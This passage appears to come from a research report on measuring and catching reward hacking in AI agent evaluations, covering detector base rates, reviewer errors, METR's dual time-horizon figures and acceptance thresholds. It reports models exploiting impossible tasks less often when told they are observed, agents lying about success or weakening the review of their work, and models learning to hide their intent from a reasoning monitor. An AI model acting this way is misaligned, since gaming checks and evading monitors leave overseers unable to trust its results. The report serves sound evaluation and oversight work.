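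A single sentence in the prompt can also greatly change the rate. On 60 impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 22 exploits with the ordinary prompt and six when the prompt added "This session is recorded". Claude Fable 5.2's rate on one of peralice's tasks fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt described it as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was small, but it suggests a low rate in an obvious test may not carry over to real work.

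There is less evidence about exploits outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis in which Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the review of their work. Transluce classified nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe cases.

### What a flag means at different base rates

Consider an imaginary detector that catches 90 percent of exploits and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest runs. The table shows what happens when it reviews 8,000 runs:

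| Share of runs that are exploits | Exploits flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Exploits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 3,600 | 200 | 95% | 400 |
| One in eight | 900 | 350 | 72% | 100 |
| One in a hundred | 72 | 396 | 15% | 8 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but when exploits are rare, most of its flags are false alarms because there are so many honest runs it can wrongly flag. These base rates are realistic. The first is somewhat below Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate on Gray Swan's tracker, the second is almost exactly GPT-5.6 Sol's on AISI's tasks, and the third is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's on the tracker. The same flag could therefore be strong evidence of an exploit for one model but probably a false alarm for another.

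The same calculation shows why unconventional solutions need their own false-alarm rate. A flag multiplies the odds that a run is an exploit:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of exploits flagged / share of honest runs flagged)

For the imaginary detector, the multiplier is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Now suppose it wrongly flags 40 percent of unconventional valid solutions. For results that look unconventional, the multiplier is then only 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25. If one in eight of those results is an exploit, a flag will be right about 24 percent of the time instead of 72 percent. Exploits may be more common among unconventional results, which would raise the 24 percent. Even so, an evaluator who used the average false-alarm rate would be much too confident in these flags.

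An evaluator can estimate the base rate from the share of runs flagged, *f*, if the detector's error rates are known:

base rate = (f − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

When one run in eight is an exploit, the detector flags 15.6 percent of runs, and the formula correctly gives 12.5 percent. But the formula works badly when exploits are rare. At a true rate of 1 percent, the detector flags 5.85 percent of runs. If the evaluator believes the false-alarm rate is 4 percent when it is actually 5, the estimate more than doubles, to about 2.2 percent. Evaluators should therefore also have people read a random sample of runs, including ones the detector cleared.

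### A second review of the same results

Discoveries can have a very low base rate of valid work. In the Erdős study, reviewers graded 200 answers and found only 13 that were correct and on target. Suppose a reviewer is right 90 percent of the time about good answers and also about bad ones. A second reviewer, with the same accuracy and independent mistakes, then reads whatever the first one accepted:

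| | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 13 | 187 | 6.5% |
| After one review | 11.7 | 18.7 | 38% |
| After two reviews | 10.5 | 1.9 | 85% |

A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time still passes more bad answers than good ones, because there were so many bad ones to begin with. The second review removes nearly all of the remaining bad answers but also rejects another good one, bringing the total loss to 2.5 of the original 13 good answers.

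The calculation fails if the reviewers share a blind spot. Of the 187 bad answers in the study, 137 had flawed mathematics and 50 were correct answers to the wrong question. If both reviewers take each question exactly as the website printed it, they will treat those 50 as good answers and accept 90 percent of them at each review. After two reviews, about 40 off-target answers and one flawed answer will remain, alongside the 10.5 good ones. Four out of five accepted answers would be bad, and a third reviewer who read the questions the same way would hardly help. One person who compared each answer with Erdős's original papers would help much more.

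Model judges probably share mistakes, especially if they come from the same company or use the same rubric. An evaluator can test this by giving two judges the same test set and measuring how often the second accepts the bad submissions that the first accepted. If that rate is much higher than the second judge's false acceptance rate across all bad submissions, the two judges' errors are not independent.

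Finding good answers among the rejected ones is much harder. The first reviewer in the example rejects about 170 answers, only 1.3 of which are good, so somebody would have to reread about 130 to find each good one. Rereading only the answers where the reviewer was unsure or objected to the method without finding a fault would be more efficient.

### Undecided results and METR's double figures

A protocol should have a third verdict, undecided, for cases where the evidence doesn't justify accepting or rejecting a result. Sediqin and colleagues use something similar in the part of their system that reruns a benchmark's grading program. If the program won't run on the saved files, the system labels the result "unverified" and doesn't count it as a trusted pass. But when its three model votes on cheating are split, the system gives the agent the benefit of the doubt and clears the run. Both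 choices are reasonable, but anyone comparing error rates needs to know about them.

Evaluators should also report how many results of each kind remain undecided. Otherwise a protocol could achieve error rates of zero by deciding only the easiest cases, and unconventional work could stay undecided indefinitely.

When the verdicts feed into a benchmark score, the evaluator can calculate the score both ways. METR does this for its *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. Language models, keyword searches and people flag possible exploits, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs before finalising the scores.

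For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published three estimates:

| Treatment of exploits | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | |

METR's standard method counts exploits as failures, which underestimates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives too high an estimate if the model could not have done so. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The second and third methods also gave estimates above 16 hours, where METR considers its current tasks unreliable. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that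 the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

The two figures for GPT-5.4 are much closer together. An AI-generated news report by Smith gives its time horizon as about 5.7 hours when exploits count as failures, and the higher figure was apparently about 13 hours. The report is a weak source, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

Reporting both figures also limits the damage from false rejections. If a reviewer mistakes an unconventional valid solution for an exploit, the lower figure is too low, but the higher one still includes the solution. The gap between the figures shows how much the result depends on how the evaluator classified disputed cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap is so wide that the result depends mostly on those classifications.

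### Setting thresholds for each use

The right threshold for accepting a result depends on what each mistake costs and how easy it is to investigate further. Let *p* be the probability that a submission is valid, *A* the cost of a false acceptance, *R* the cost of a false rejection, and *k* the cost of a further review that would settle the matter. The expected costs are:

- accept now: (1 − p) × A
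- reject now: p × R
- investigate: k

The evaluator should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. This means rejecting the result when *p* is below k / R, accepting it when *p* is above 1 − k / A, and leaving it undecided in between until someone has investigated it. If further review never has the lowest expected loss, there is no undecided range, and the evaluator should accept the result when *p* exceeds A / (A + R).

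The following costs are invented, with one further review as the unit:

| Use | False acceptance | False rejection | Reject below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 5 | 1 | 83% | 83% |
| Benchmark score | 4 | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| Accepting a discovery | 50 | 20 | 5% | 98% |

People can't review every doubtful verdict during training. Because training reinforces exploits, a strict threshold makes sense, but it also discourages some unconventional methods. Leaving doubtful runs out of training, instead of giving them a low reward, can reduce this harm. The system won't learn from the unusual method, but training won't penalise it for using that method either. People can review a sample of these runs and add any good methods to the accepted solutions.

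The measured error rates will also become outdated as training changes the system. Rogero notes that when a monitor of a model's written reasoning is part of the training signal, the model can learn to hide its intentions in that reasoning while still exploiting the task. Developers should therefore repeat the measurements during training and keep at least one detector out of the training signal.

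For benchmark scores, the two mistakes are about equally bad. A benchmark usually has few enough disputed runs that people can read those with the largest effect on the result. The evaluator can then report the result with and without credit for the remaining disputed runs. The thresholds should be the same for every model so that comparisons are fair.

**Accepting a discovery.** Evaluators can investigate almost any result with a reasonable chance of being valid, because there are fewer candidates and a good one may be very valuable. As with flags on transcripts, they should reject a result only for a specific fault, but they should require very strong evidence before announcing a discovery. Under the invented figures for how bad each error is, a result with a 90 percent chance of being valid would stay undecided.

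These thresholds are only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, which comes from the protocol's error rates and the base rate. For an unconventional result, the evaluator needs the false rejection rate for unconventional work, which researchers have measured least.

### Published error rates compared

The figures in the table below come from very different submissions, so they can't be used to rank the protocols. For example, a model judge missed nothing in Ghosh's contest problems but missed a large share of exploits in the bigger software projects of ImpossibleBench. A blank cell means the study did not measure that kind of error. The last column is empty because none of these studies reports a separate rate for unconventional valid solutions.

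| Protocol | Study | Invalid work missed or accepted | Valid work rejected | Unconventional valid work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts reading papers | BMJ experiment | 67–71% of planted major errors | | |
| Held-out tests | EvilGenie | 3 of 8 exploits | None found | |
| Model judge, short programs | EvilGenie | No known exploits | 1 false alarm on 145 problems | |
| Model judge, contest problems | Ghosh | 0 of 55 exploits | At most 5 of 202 | |
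| Fixed rules, contest problems | Ghosh | 28 of 55 exploits | At most 5 of 202 | |
| Model judge, software projects | Zhong and colleagues | 35–58% of exploits | | |
| Repaired verifier from the hacker-fixer loop | KernelBench | 0 of 133 attempts at published exploits | 2% | |
| Verifier from the hacker-fixer loop | Terminal Bench | 39% of published exploits | 35%, up from 24% | |
| Provenance tracing | Sediqin and colleagues | 2 of 38 planted values without a source, 43 of 45 written by code | No rate, but all 63 checked flags were right | |
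| Comparing transcripts | TRACE | Only a combined score, 63% macro F1 | | |
| Model judge, long research transcripts | HackBench | 27% of exploit commands | | |
| Aletheia's built-in verifier | Erdős study | 187 of 200 accepted and graded answers | | |
| Expert panel | First Proof, second batch | | | |
| Debate before human judges | Carro and colleagues | 42% of verdicts wrong, both kinds together | | |
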